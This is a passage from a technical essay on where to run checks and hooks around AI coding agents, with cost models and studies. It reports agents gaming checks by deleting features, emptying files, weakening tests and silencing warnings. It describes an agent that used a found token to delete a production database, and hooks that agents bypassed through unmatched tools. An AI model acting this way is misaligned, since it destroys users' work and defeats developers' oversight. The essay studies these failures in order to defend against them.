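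Koch's design also limits what each result can prove. A unit test can't stand in for a person's approval, and a passed test doesn't cancel a failed one for the same requirement. If someone grants an exception, it is recorded as "waived" rather than "passed". Once checking has begun, nobody can loosen the rules for that change, so the agent can't respond to a failure by switching to an easier standard. A second language model reviewing the code doesn't count as an independent authority just because it has a different prompt.

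These rules are still a proposal: Koch has shown in tests that software can encode them, but hasn't tested whether they reduce faults in real projects. *Loop Engineering* (2026) records one case from a deployment at MewDesign in which the workflow stopped instead of reusing an old approval and an old CI result. This evidence is a little closer to practice and shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism matters.

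Requiring fresh results also slows a busy project. If ten changes are waiting, CI takes 20 minutes, and each merge makes the other results stale, the tenth change waits three hours even if every test passes. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes the extremes of this trade-off as a gate that keeps out bad changes by rejecting everything, which makes it useless, and a permissive gate that accepts evidence from the wrong version.

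The gate can also become outdated. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes stale gates, which reject good work until someone complains, from hollow gates, which still run but no longer constrain anything. For example, a gate becomes hollow if a team moves its tests to a new directory, the CI job still points to the old one, and the test runner accepts an empty directory. The runner will then report success on every change.

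### What late feedback costs

By the end of a turn, the agent may have built a lot on its first mistake. If it assumes in the first file that times are local when they are in UTC, and then writes nine more files on that assumption, it has ten files to reconsider when a test fails at the end. If the session is over by the time CI fails, someone has to pass the failure to an agent, which has to read enough to understand the task again. Richardson can have a coding agent start automatically when a code-health review fails, which saves the developer time, but the agent still has to do that reading.

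Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy improved more when their harness rejected work earlier. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose by 2.1 points when the harness rejected work at the end of a run, and by 6.0 points when it sent the same kind of rejection earlier, to leave time for checking and repair. On SWE-bench, earlier rejection increased the gain from 4.1 to 6.2 points. In one run, the critic correctly found that a program didn't clean up after cancelled tasks, but too late for the agent to finish the repair within its 45-minute limit.

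Aria had a similar drawback. The harness blocked builds, so the agent couldn't use Coq to check a doubtful step during an attempt. Aria's slowest lemma took 5.8 hours and four retries, an average of more than an hour per attempt. For hard problems, a team might do better to let the agent run the checker at any time and use the end-of-turn hook only for the final check.

Another remedy is to divide a long task into phases with a check at the end of each. In *StateM*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the agent has to meet set conditions before it can leave a phase. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against a reference score of 83.1%. But the researchers had developed the rules for these phases on that benchmark, and the system also changes the agent's instructions and how it recovers from errors, so the gain can't be attributed to the checks alone. On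 new business tasks, the average gain was only about half a point.

A team can get both early feedback and a binding decision at the end by running the same linter and fast tests in two places. The run on the developer's machine reports failures to the agent within seconds, and the agent can't skip the run on the server. Both runs need the same tool versions and settings, or a change can pass one and fail the other.

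## Which faults each placement can catch

A check can prevent damage only if it runs once the fault is detectable and before the fault has an effect. Later checks can examine more of the change, but by then the agent may have run the faulty code or sent something outside the project.

Take an invented example. A Python web service records customers' orders, and a developer asks an agent for a command that exports them to a spreadsheet. The agent works in five steps:

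1. It adds an old release of a spreadsheet library to `requirements.txt` and installs it.
2. It renames the function `get_orders` to `fetch_orders` in `data/orders.py`.
3. It creates `data/export.py`, with untidy spacing. The file imports a price formatter from `web/routes.py`, the module that answers web requests, although the project forbids its data layer to depend on its web code.
4. It updates the four calls to the renamed function, in `web/routes.py` and `reports.py`.
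5. It runs the export once, reports that it works and commits the change. It has not written a test for the command.

The rename is correct work, but it looks like a fault between steps 2 and 4. The other four items are real faults. Each table cell shows whether a check at that point has the information it needs, then what effect the fault has had.

| Item | Before the write | After the edit | End of turn | Commit or CI |
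|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated dependency | Yes, with a registry lookup. No effect yet | Yes. No effect yet, unless an install command added it | Yes. The agent has installed and run it | Yes. The same, and CI installs it again |
| Bad formatting | Yes. No effect | Yes. Untidy file, same behaviour | Yes. By CI, the commit contains it |
| Function renamed before its callers | No, the callers change later. No effect yet | No, for the same reason. Old calls fail if anything runs them | Yes. Any call the agent missed fails | Yes. By CI, the commit contains any missed call |
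| Data layer imports a web route | Yes, if the import is direct. No effect yet | Yes, if the import is direct. Code still works | Yes. Newer code may depend on it | Yes. The same |
| No test for the command | No, the agent may still write one. No effect yet | No, for the same reason. No effect yet | Yes. A bug may have gone unnoticed | Yes. The same |

Delaying the dependency check has no benefit, because the registry would return the same result an hour later. However, tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that this fault is unlikely in Python.

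A check before the write can detect the forbidden import from the file's path and one line of its text, if someone has written the project's rule as a program. An indirect import is harder to find because the check has to follow imports through the whole project. Suppose `data/export.py` imports `helpers.py`, and a later edit makes `helpers.py` import `web/routes.py`. The data layer now depends on web code, but neither file breaks the rule on its own.

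Hooks that run on edits cannot catch the missing test, because they start when the agent changes a file, and leaving out a test changes no file. A hook at the end of the turn can run the test suite with a coverage tool, which records the lines that the tests execute, and report that no test runs the export command.

### Half-finished changes

After step 2, a type checker would report four errors, one for each old call, which would all disappear at step 4. A hook that required a clean result before each write would block correct work here, as it would with the `timezone` argument to `parse_date`.

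The agent could satisfy such a hook at every step by keeping `get_orders` as a second name for the function, updating the callers, and then deleting the old name. But this takes extra edits, and the agent may forget to delete the old name, leaving it in the code.

The check can also be more tolerant. Du, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Trellis*, built a system that compiles an agent's code while the model is still writing it. When the compiler reports an error, Trellis returns to an earlier point in the same edit and has the model write the rest again. The researchers recognised that requiring every edit to compile could obstruct a change that needs several edits, so Trellis lets two kinds of error stand:

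- errors that were in the file before the edit;
- errors outside the edited lines that involve a name used inside them.

For example, if an edit adds an argument to a function, an old call further down the file now has an error that involves the function's name. Trellis can leave that error for a later edit, but it would still try to repair a misspelt variable inside the edited lines.

This rule can't distinguish a call that the agent is about to update from one that it has forgotten, so the project still needs a full check at the end. To measure how often agents leave such errors behind when they work without Trellis, Du and colleagues ran OpenCode with three open-weight models on tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript. Depending on the model, 24% to 37% of the attempts that produced a patch introduced at least one compiler error along the way, and 30% to 74% of those attempts still had compiler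 errors in the final patch. In 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with errors, the agent had introduced an error and then never compiled the affected file again. An end-of-turn hook that compiled the changed files would have caught these errors.

With Trellis, the share of changed files that compiled rose by 2.7 to 10.5 percentage points, and the share of tests passed by 2.0 to 6.7 points. The number of fully solved tasks did not change significantly, since code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The models were mid-sized, and the researchers expect stronger ones to make fewer compiler errors, though each may cost more to repair. Python has no comparable compile step, so the order service would need a type checker or tests to find a missed call.

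### Secrets that leave before the commit

Timing matters most for secrets such as passwords and access keys. Suppose that in step 5 the export can't connect to the database. The agent runs `printenv`, which lists the machine's settings, including the database password. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends it to the company that runs the model. The agent then fixes a typo in the server's address and commits its work. A scanner that searches commits for secrets finds nothing because the commit doesn't contain the password, but the password has already left the machine.

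*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies a gap in existing defences: repository scanners examine stored files, but an agent can leak a secret through output that isn't stored in a form they can scan. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, traces some leaks to programs written for a person at a terminal. Such a program may print a key for debugging. When an agent runs it, the key stays in the conversation, where anyone who can question the agent can ask for it.

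A secret can also leave in a prompt, when a developer pastes a key while debugging, or in a file read, when the agent opens `.env`. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, released hooks for all three routes in April 2026. According to its *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* (2026), the scanner could block a prompt before the model received it, and a file read or command before the agent carried it out. After a tool call, it could only send the developer a desktop notification. The `printenv` command itself contains no secret, so the first version would have let it run and then alerted the developer, while the model received the password.

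GitGuardian has since closed part of this gap. In some agents, its scanner can now replace a tool's output before the model receives it, according to *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks*.

| Where the secret appears | GitGuardian's hooks, April 2026 | GitGuardian's hooks, later version | Commit scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Block it | Block it in nearly all supported agents | Finds nothing |
| File the agent is about to read | Block the read | Block the read | Finds it only if the file is in the commit |
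| Command output | Notify the developer | Withhold it in Codex, Mistral Vibe and Claude Code; at most notify elsewhere | Finds nothing |

Even where the hook withholds the output, the command has already run and its effects remain, and copies of the secret may remain too. Codex and Mistral Vibe still write the original output to session files on the developer's machine. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's telemetry records the original output before the hook replaces it, so a company that collects this data may be storing the secret centrally.

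Some file contents reach the model without any tool call. If a developer mentions a file with `@` in a Claude Code prompt, the harness inserts the file's text directly, and no pre-write hook runs. A developer can prevent this with a permission rule that denies reading the file.

GitGuardian detects secrets on its own servers, so a second company receives the prompts and tool calls that the hook checks. Sonar's *Secrets scanning* describes similar hooks, including one for Codex that tries to remove only the secret from a tool's output. That would suit the `printenv` case, where the agent needs the server's address but not the password. Both companies are describing products they sell, and GitGuardian doesn't document how many secrets its hooks miss.

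It is also unclear how often secrets leave by these routes. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. These figures cover only secrets in commits, which a commit scanner can find, and not those that left earlier in a prompt or in command output. The difference may also come partly from who uses the tool and for what, and GitGuardian cautions against reading it as a simple failure of the tool. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) adds, about GitGuardian's count for the year before, that detecting a secret does not show that it still worked or that anyone misused it.

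A password in a model provider's logs is probably less dangerous than one in a public repository, where anyone can copy it. But the team can't find out who has read the logged password, so it should replace the password and disable the old one. A notification is therefore still useful even though it comes too late to prevent the exposure. Credentials that expire quickly also limit the damage from a leak.

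### When a check on every edit pays

For faults that someone can repair, the choice of placement is mostly a question of time. Suppose the project will check the finished change in any case, and the team is deciding whether to run the same check after every edit as well. The answer depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that an edit has a fault the check finds;
- *L*, the cost of repairing that fault late, after the final check;
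- *E*, the cost of repairing it early, right after the edit;
- *t*, the time the check takes to run;
- *f*, the share of edits that the check wrongly blocks;
- *B*, the cost of one false block.

Without the extra check, late repairs cost *p* × *L* per edit on average. With it, each edit costs *t* for the run, *p* × *E* for early repairs and *f* × *B* for false blocks. The extra check therefore pays when

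*p* × (*L* − *E*) > *t* + *f* × *B*

Suppose one edit in twenty has a fault (*p* = 0.05), and repairing it early saves 120 seconds. Suppose also that the check wrongly blocks one edit in fifty (*f* = 0.02), and each false block wastes 60 seconds. On average, the early check then saves 0.05 × 120 = 6 seconds per edit, and false blocks lose 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 seconds. The check saves time overall if it runs in less than 4.8 seconds.

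| Check | Saving per edit | Cost per edit | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, after every edit | 6 s | 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 s | Yes |
| 10 seconds, after every edit | 6 s | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 s | No |
| 10 seconds, once every five edits | Somewhat under 6 s | At most 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 s | Probably |
| 2 seconds, but one edit in ten wrongly blocked | 6 s | 2 + 6 = 8 s | No |
| The same, but it only reports, and a wrong report costs 10 seconds | 6 s | 2 + 1 = 3 s | Yes |

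The last two rows show how half-finished changes affect the calculation. During a rename, a fast type checker may report errors in many correct edits. If it blocks those edits, the disruption can outweigh the benefit of early repairs. If it only reports the errors, the agent can read them and carry on, so the check is still worth running.

Measurements from Du and colleagues suggest that these numbers are roughly realistic, at least for compiler errors. After detecting such an error, agents took 93 to 207 seconds on average to repair it, depending on the model. More than half of the repairs changed only one to five lines. In 40% to 60% of repairs, the changes within the originally edited lines were enough to fix the error. Many early repairs should therefore be short. Du and colleagues count errors per task, not per edit, but if a task takes ten edits and errors are independent, their figures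 imply a *p* of about 3% to 5%.

They don't measure *E*, though, and the result is sensitive to it. If an early repair takes 30 seconds and *p* is 3%, the saving is between about 2 and 5 seconds per edit. At the lower end, even a 2-second check barely saves as much time as it takes, before counting any false blocks.

The false-block rate is harder to estimate. Trellis's modified TypeScript checker wrongly rejected 2 of 2,565 files, but the files came from existing repositories rather than changes in progress. A team can get a better estimate by counting how many errors in its own hook's log disappeared when the agent made an edit it had already planned.

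Trellis applies a similar rule to each error as it occurs. It retries a repair only while the estimated number of tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) is lower than for handing the error back to the agent, and each failed attempt lowers the estimated chance of success. With the smallest model, Trellis increased the average task time from 2.8 to 3.4 minutes because the model wrote code faster than the compiler could check it. If models get faster, repairs will take less time but a slow test suite won't, which weakens the case for running it after every edit.

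### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule assumes that a late repair is possible. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants Are Unpredictable. GitGuardian AI Hooks Give You Control*, describes a case where repair was doubtful at best. In April 2026 PocketOS reported that an agent had deleted the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. While working on a login problem in a test environment, the agent found an access token with broad rights in an unrelated file and used it to make the destructive request. The agent had instructions to be careful with destructive operations.

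McDaniel works for GitGuardian and uses the case to promote its hooks, but the timing is clear regardless. A single request caused the damage, so checks on edits and commits had nothing to examine. A hook before the tool call could have refused the request. A hook on file reads might have kept the token from the agent, if it had recognised the token as a secret.

A team could try to fit such a loss into the rule by making *L* very large. Suppose losing the database would set the team back 1,000 hours of work, or 3.6 million seconds. If one tool call in a million causes that loss, a check that prevents it saves an average of 3.6 seconds per call. By the figures above, a 2-second check would be barely worthwhile and a 10-second one would not. If the chance is one in 100,000, the saving is 36 seconds and both would be worthwhile. The team can't tell which chance is right from a log of a few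 thousand harmless calls, so the result depends on a guess.

Averages are also the wrong measure for actions that can't be undone. Seconds lost on one edit and saved on another cancel out over a month, but time saved on ordinary edits can't restore a lost database. A team should decide in advance which irreversible actions are unacceptable and block them before they happen, however rare they are.

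For the export command, the team might require approval before the agent connects to the production database or sends the spreadsheet anywhere. The team could also give the agent a database account that can only read orders. The agent then couldn't delete orders through that account, even with a command the hook's author didn't anticipate.

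## Whether a passed check means the fault was repaired

In the invented order service, `data/export.py` imports a price formatter from `web/routes.py`, which the project forbids. Suppose a hook reports the import and the agent makes another edit. The check will pass if the agent moved the formatter into a module that both layers can use, but it will also pass if the agent deleted `data/export.py`, and the export command with it.

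Some developers treat a passed check as evidence that the fault was repaired. They reason that the check applies the same rule every time, and that an agent that can write an export command can presumably also move a function. Others expect an agent told to clear a finding to do it the easiest way, which may mean deleting the code, weakening the test or silencing the warning.

### An experiment with planted defects

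*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often each happens. The study used copies of ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java, and 30 pull requests that each added a small feature. Twenty-five of the pull requests contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other five were correct.

Claude Code worked on each pull request with no person involved, using a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), a medium one (Claude Sonnet 5.5) or a large one (Claude Fable 5.1). It worked in three settings:

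- **Alone.** The agent had to review the pull request against the project's conventions and structure, and fix any problems it introduced.
- **With findings.** The agent had to fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker configured with each project's rules. Each finding gave the location of the fault and the goal of the repair, but no patch. CodeAssure also had a deletion check, which reported when the agent had removed a file that the pull request added. If findings remained after the first attempt, the agent got a second one.
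- **With findings, deletion check off.** Everything else stayed the same.

Each model worked on each pull request five times in each setting, for 1,350 runs in total. A separate program then scored the final commit of each run. It counted a defect as gone if the planted fault was no longer there, however the agent had removed it. It counted a run as repaired only if every defect was gone and every non-test file that the pull request had added still existed and contained code.

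A file can survive and still be broken, so Wynter also built the repaired versions and inspected the changes. The strictest measure counts only repairs that compile and keep the feature.

| Model and setting | Defect gone | Repaired | Repaired, compiles and keeps its feature | Runs that removed the feature | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 38% | 28% | 26% | 13 of 125 | $0.18 |
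| Haiku with findings | 91% | 86% | 69% | 7 of 125 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet alone | 72% | 47% | 46% | 31 of 125 | $0.06 |
| Sonnet with findings | 96% | 94% | 90% | 2 of 125 | $0.17 |
| Fable alone | 80% | 45% | 45% | 44 of 125 | $0.91 |
| Fable with findings | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0 of 125 | $1.73 |

On the strictest measure, the repair rate rose by 43 to 48 percentage points for every model, far more than chance would explain. But the table also supports the sceptics, because Fable working alone got rid of the defects in 80% of runs and properly repaired them in only 45%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 44 runs in which it removed the feature. A team that checked only whether the defect was gone would have rated Fable above Sonnet, although the two produced usable repairs equally often.

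Most deletions happened when the defect was in a file that the pull request had just added. In a literal sense, deleting such a file fixes the problem that the pull request introduced. Wynter suggests that a more capable model may be more willing to take drastic steps, but did not test this.

### Finding the rule was harder than fixing the code

The findings made the most difference where the rule isn't evident from the code. The ranges below cover the three models and include only repairs made before the build check.

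| Defect | Example | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | A renamed function with old calls left behind | 14 to 15 of 15 runs | 11 to 15 of 15 |
| Project convention | Console output in service code | 11 to 21 of 40 | 38 to 40 of 40 |
| Architecture rule | A data-layer file that imports a web route, or a command without its required test | 5 to 19 of 45 | 35 to 45 of 45 |
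| Several defects | Two or three of the above in separate files | 4 to 8 of 25 | 22 to 25 of 25 |

General advice helped much less. Wynter also gave Haiku and Sonnet the comments from GitHub Copilot's automatic code review, which ran with default settings and no added project rules. The comments made no significant difference to how often the models repaired the defects.

Standard tools also missed most of the defects. Wynter tried nine free static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it. Together they found 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust compiler and its linter, counted as one tool, found six. Three of those six were forbidden dependencies between packages that also created a cycle, so the build failed. Five of the nine tools, including Ruff and ESLint, found nothing.

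CodeAssure detected all 31 defects, but it was given the rules they broke, while the free tools ran without any project rules. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing a project's rules, but it is little evidence of which tool is better. If a team's hook runs only standard linters, a clean result isn't evidence that the agent followed the project's architecture. Semgrep and SonarQube, among others, let a team add its own rules.

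### What the deletion check changed

The main results combine the effects of telling the agent what is wrong and of preventing it from passing checks by deletion. The comparison with the deletion check turned off separates these two effects.

| Model | Removed the feature, alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 13 of 125 runs | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet | 31 | 29 | 2 |
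| Fable | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The deletion check reduced deletions by Haiku and Sonnet, while precise findings had little or no effect on them. The check barely changed how often the defect was gone, so it turned deletions into repairs. On the strictest measure, it raised the repair rate from 54% to 69% for Haiku and from 70% to 90% for Sonnet. Fable's rise from 85% to 93% could be due to chance. In one project, Fable kept the files it would otherwise have deleted, but nine of its rewrites did not compile.

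The check also made each run 13% to 42% more expensive, because rewriting code takes more work than deleting it.

Some agents still got past the deletion check. One Haiku run emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the check did not cover. Others removed a feature from inside a file. In two Python pull requests, the planted defect made the schema layer, which defines valid data, import from the service layer. In an order service, for example, the schema might import a service function to reject unknown currencies. The agent should move that validation somewhere the rule allows. If it deletes the validation instead, the import is gone and the file remains, but the service now accepts any currency. Wynter found 21 such removals among 202 Python repairs, and eight of the removals happened with both the findings and the deletion check in place.

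### When the check reports only part of the fault

One pull request added a required argument to a shared function but left four calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. When Haiku was given CodeAssure's findings, it fixed that call and left the other three unchanged in four of five runs, and CodeAssure then reported nothing more. Without the findings, Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs.

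A partial check can therefore be worse than no check, because the agent may assume the findings are complete. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the argument a default value, which fixes all four calls at once. CodeAssure's developers have since changed the checker to report every call. A hook's message can also state that the list may be incomplete and instruct the agent to search for similar cases.

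The clean pull requests show the opposite risk. Agents working alone changed or deleted correct code in 16 of 25 runs with Haiku and in every run with Sonnet and Fable. In five of those Sonnet and Fable runs, the agent deleted the feature. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. But the instructions differed. The agents working alone had to look for problems, while the agents with CodeAssure had to fix the problems on a list, which was empty. Even so, the result is another reason to avoid a hook that only prompts the agent to say whether it is sure.

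### What a usable repair costs

The mean costs per run in the first table include failed runs. Dividing them by the share of runs that ended in a usable repair gives the cost of one usable repair.

| Model | Alone | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | $0.70 | $0.61 |
| Sonnet | $0.13 | $0.19 |
| Fable | $2.03 | $1.86 |

When given findings, Sonnet repaired the fault in twice as many runs as Fable alone, at less than a fifth of the cost per run. Sonnet alone appears even cheaper, but more than half of its runs ended without a usable repair, and a person would have to find out which ones. The figures include CodeAssure's usage charges but not licences or the time spent writing down a project's rules.

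### How far the results apply to hooks

Wynter works for CodeAssure Labs, which sells the checker. The study has some protection against bias. Wynter's team defined each defect and how to score it before the runs, the scoring program doesn't use CodeAssure, and the outcome of every run is public. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the statistics, but they can't freely judge the repairs, because the agents' transcripts and code changes are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

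The defects were planted, and the checker covered the types of rule they broke. A real project's rules are usually less complete, so the benefit there would probably be smaller. All three models came from one company and ran in one agent, and the sample of 25 defective pull requests was small.

The agents also had no compiler and could not run tests. All 50 repairs that failed to compile were in Rust or C++, and an agent with a compiler would probably have corrected many of them. Nobody ran the projects' tests on the repaired code, so some repairs counted as usable may still behave wrongly.

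The agent requested the findings through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, rather than receiving them from a hook. A hook could deliver the same text, with the location and the goal of the repair, and could also check for deleted files. An agent would probably use such a message much as it did in the study, but how often it would repair or delete the code is a guess, for two reasons that point in opposite directions.

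The agents in the study were cleaning up existing pull requests, whereas an agent interrupted by a hook still has the developer's request in its context. If that request was to build an export command, deleting `data/export.py` would undo the agent's own task, so deletion may be rarer. But the agents in the study could stop after two attempts even if findings remained. An end-of-turn hook may keep sending the agent back until the check passes, which puts more pressure on it to make the check pass by any means.

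The deletion-check comparison is the most useful result for designing hooks because Wynter switched off that check and changed nothing else in the set-up. The agents with and without findings also had different instructions and different numbers of attempts, so the gain of 43 to 48 points can't be attributed to the findings alone.

### Weakened tests and silenced warnings

An agent has other ways to get past a failing test without repairing the fault. It can delete the test, change the expected value, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench*, using tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass only by violating it. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of realistic tasks and 54% of another. On the second set, the rate fell to 9% when the model could flag the task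 for a person instead.

Newer models do better, though not uniformly. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5 on similar but simpler tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found some gaming of tests in all three commercial agents it examined, but gaming declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

The evidence from ordinary work is much less worrying. Dhuri looked for tampering in the 504 ordinary steps of the rules-file experiment. Agents edited test files in 445 of them, as the tasks required. They never marked a test to be skipped, and the finished code never passed the agent's version of the tests while failing the original ones.

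The evidence from real projects is unclear. For *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), Milanese, Salzano and colleagues examined 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects. They measured how many modified tests lost all their assertions, the lines that compare a result with its expected value. The share was 0.79% when an agent was involved and 0.49% when there was no sign of one. The cases cluster in a few projects, and some may be harmless moves of assertions into helper functions, so Milanese and colleagues draw no conclusion either way.

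These results probably differ because Dhuri's tasks had an honest solution and Zhong and colleagues' had none. A false block also leaves the agent without an honest solution, so it can lead to bad code as well as wasted time. Letting the agent leave the fault in place and report it to the developer may be a partial remedy. In Zhong and colleagues' study, this worked well for OpenAI's models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

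Agents can also write tests that check little. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent test commits. A mock stands in for a real part of the program, such as the database. Mocks are often useful, but a test that replaces too much of the program can pass even when the real parts don't work together.

Even a test that an agent writes in good faith shares the agent's misunderstandings. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests. The rate over all stages was 50.4%, so passing the agents' own tests barely predicted passing the hidden ones. Codex CLI's mistaken completion reports in Dhuri's experiment had the same cause. An end-of-turn hook that runs the test suite is therefore strongest when the suite includes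 tests that the agent didn't write.

Silencing a warning is easier than weakening a test, because it often takes a single comment. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that handled 1,000 warnings from the analysis tool SonarQube. The agent classified 304 as false alarms and tried to silence them. The researchers checked 100 of those classifications and found 19 wrong. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, is small and old by current standards, so a newer one may make fewer of these errors.

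### Pairing each check with another

Joos and colleagues' system accepts a change only if the project builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear, and the existing tests pass. The build and test requirements protect the program while the agent works on removing the warning. With no requirements, the system would have accepted 249 changes that the full set rejects. It would have accepted 123 such changes if only the build were required, and 9 if only the tests were left out.

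The three checks caught most bad repairs but couldn't catch a wrongly silenced warning, because a comment that hides a warning doesn't break the build or the tests. The researchers inspected 178 code changes that had passed all three checks and found only 8 wrong, but 19 of 100 decisions to silence a warning were wrong. A team that uses such a system should review new suppression comments first.

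The general lesson is to pair each check for a fault with one for whatever the agent might sacrifice to clear it.

| The hook reports | Shortcut | What must survive | Paired check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden import | Delete the file, or the function that needs the import | Files and public functions | Compare the lists from before and after the repair |
| Failing test | Delete, skip or weaken the test | The original tests | Run the earlier version of the tests on the new code |
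| Linter warning | Add a comment that hides it | The linter's view of the code | List every new suppression comment |
| Type error | Change what the code does | The program's behaviour | Compare the compiled output |
| Missing test | Add a test that checks nothing | The purpose of the test | Break the new command on purpose and confirm that the test fails |

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) built the fourth pair as a post-edit hook. The agent had to clear type errors from old JavaScript code by adding type annotations, which have no effect when the program runs. After each edit, the hook converted the file to plain JavaScript and compared the result with the original output. If the two differed, the agent had changed the program's behaviour, and the hook alerted it.

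The agents cleared all 633 errors in two company projects with no change in behaviour, but they left 409 suppression comments, of which Pohle counts 383 as necessary and 26 as avoidable. Many were necessary because of the paired check. Some errors pointed to real bugs that the agents couldn't fix without changing the program's behaviour, so they marked those for a person to review. Some faults therefore remain in the code despite the final count of zero errors, and only the comments show where they are.

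For a team that wants to build its own pairs, suppression comments are an easy place to start. This command lists common ones that the agent has added since the commit stored in `$start`:

```bash
git diff "$start" | grep -E '^\+.*(# noqa|# type: ignore|eslint-disable|NOSONAR|@ts-expect-error)'
```

New files that Git doesn't yet track need a separate search.

Deleted files need more care. Git can list the committed files that have disappeared, but if the agent created `data/export.py` in the current turn and then deleted it, Git has no record of it. The hook has to keep its own list:

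1. When a check first reports a fault, the hook records the project's files, public functions and tests.
2. The agent makes its repair, and the check runs again.
3. If the fault is gone, the hook compares the project with its record.
4. If something is missing, the hook names it in a message to the agent.

Listing functions as well as files would catch some of the removals that got past CodeAssure, such as a deleted validator. It wouldn't catch a function that still exists but no longer does anything. The project needs a test of the function's behaviour to catch that.

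A paired check can also be wrong. Sometimes deletion is the right repair, for example when the forbidden import is in a function that nothing calls, and some tasks require changing an old test. In most cases the paired check should report what is missing and let the agent either restore it or explain the removal to the developer. In Wynter's study, a report was usually enough, but in six runs the agent saw the report and still did not restore the file it had deleted. If something is still missing when the agent finishes its turn, the hook should report this to the developer, because the original check now passes.

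## How hooks fail in use

A hook's trigger is deterministic, because the harness starts a matching hook whatever the model outputs. Developers often recommend hooks for this reason. Richardson calls his pre-commit hook deterministic in *GenAI-based development platform*, and the slogan in Understanding Data's *Edit-Locking Hand-Crafted Logic with Agent Hooks* is "Prompts are suggestions. Hooks are walls." But a hook protects the code only if it covers every tool that can make the change, it runs without an error, and its settings stay as the developer left them. Even Understanding Data backs up its hooks with a CI check that compares hashes of the protected code.

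### Changes that bypass the hook

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026), Eisele describes a gap in his own hook. He wanted IBM's Bob to update one endpoint of a small Java application and its test without changing the application's configuration. His pre-write hook, which he attached to the tool `write_file`, allowed edits only in two source directories. The agent made the right changes and the test passed, but Eisele saw in the tool calls that the hook had checked neither edit, because the agent had used a different tool, `apply_diff`, which changes a file by applying a patch.

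Eisele extended the matcher to four of Bob's editing tools. On the next attempt, the hook blocked an edit to a permitted Java file because the script couldn't find the edit's arguments in the field that IBM documents. He made the script accept several field names, and the edits went through. The false block exposed the mismatch at once. If the script had allowed any edit whose path it couldn't find, it would have appeared to work while checking nothing.

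The wider matcher still leaves out shell commands, as Eisele points out. The folder restriction in *agent-guard*, a Claude Code hook on PyPI, also applies only to the file tools, and the hook just searches shell commands for risky operations. Reading commands more carefully can't fully close this gap, because a hook receives the command as text, and `npm run build` may start programs that write to files not named in the command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) therefore recommends limits set by the operating system, which apply to every program the agent starts.

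Anthropic's documentation points to several smaller gaps in Claude Code:

| How the developer set up the hook | What it misses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher lists `Edit` and `Write` | Notebook edits, which use a separate tool | Add `NotebookEdit` |
| Matcher lists only `Bash` | Commands that run through PowerShell on Windows | Add `PowerShell` |
| Matcher is `mcp__files`, to cover a Model Context Protocol server named "files" | All of the server's tools, because Claude Code reads this as one exact name | Use `mcp__files__.*` |
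| Script looks for `/config/` in the path | Every file on Windows, where paths contain backslashes | Convert the separators first |
| Script compares the path with the main project folder | Edits in a worktree, a second checkout of the same repository | Recognise the directory in any checkout |
| Hook is in the developer's personal settings | Most cloud sessions, which don't read those settings | Put it in the repository's settings |

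None of these counts as a failed hook, so no error message appears.

A hook whose matcher lists tools checks only the ones its author thought of. A default-deny hook refuses any call that no rule allows, so if an update gives the agent a new editing tool, the hook refuses it until someone adds a rule. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute call default-deny the most critical pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026). Because default-deny also refuses every harmless new tool, it suits access to production systems better than everyday editing.

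A hook also does nothing on a machine where nobody has installed it. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a repository with a documented one-line command for installing its hook. Meiklejohn argues that agents skip such a command because it doesn't help with their task, and that the agents most in need of the hook are the least likely to install it. Committing a harness hook's settings to the repository removes the need for this installation step.

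### Comparing the hook's log with the disk

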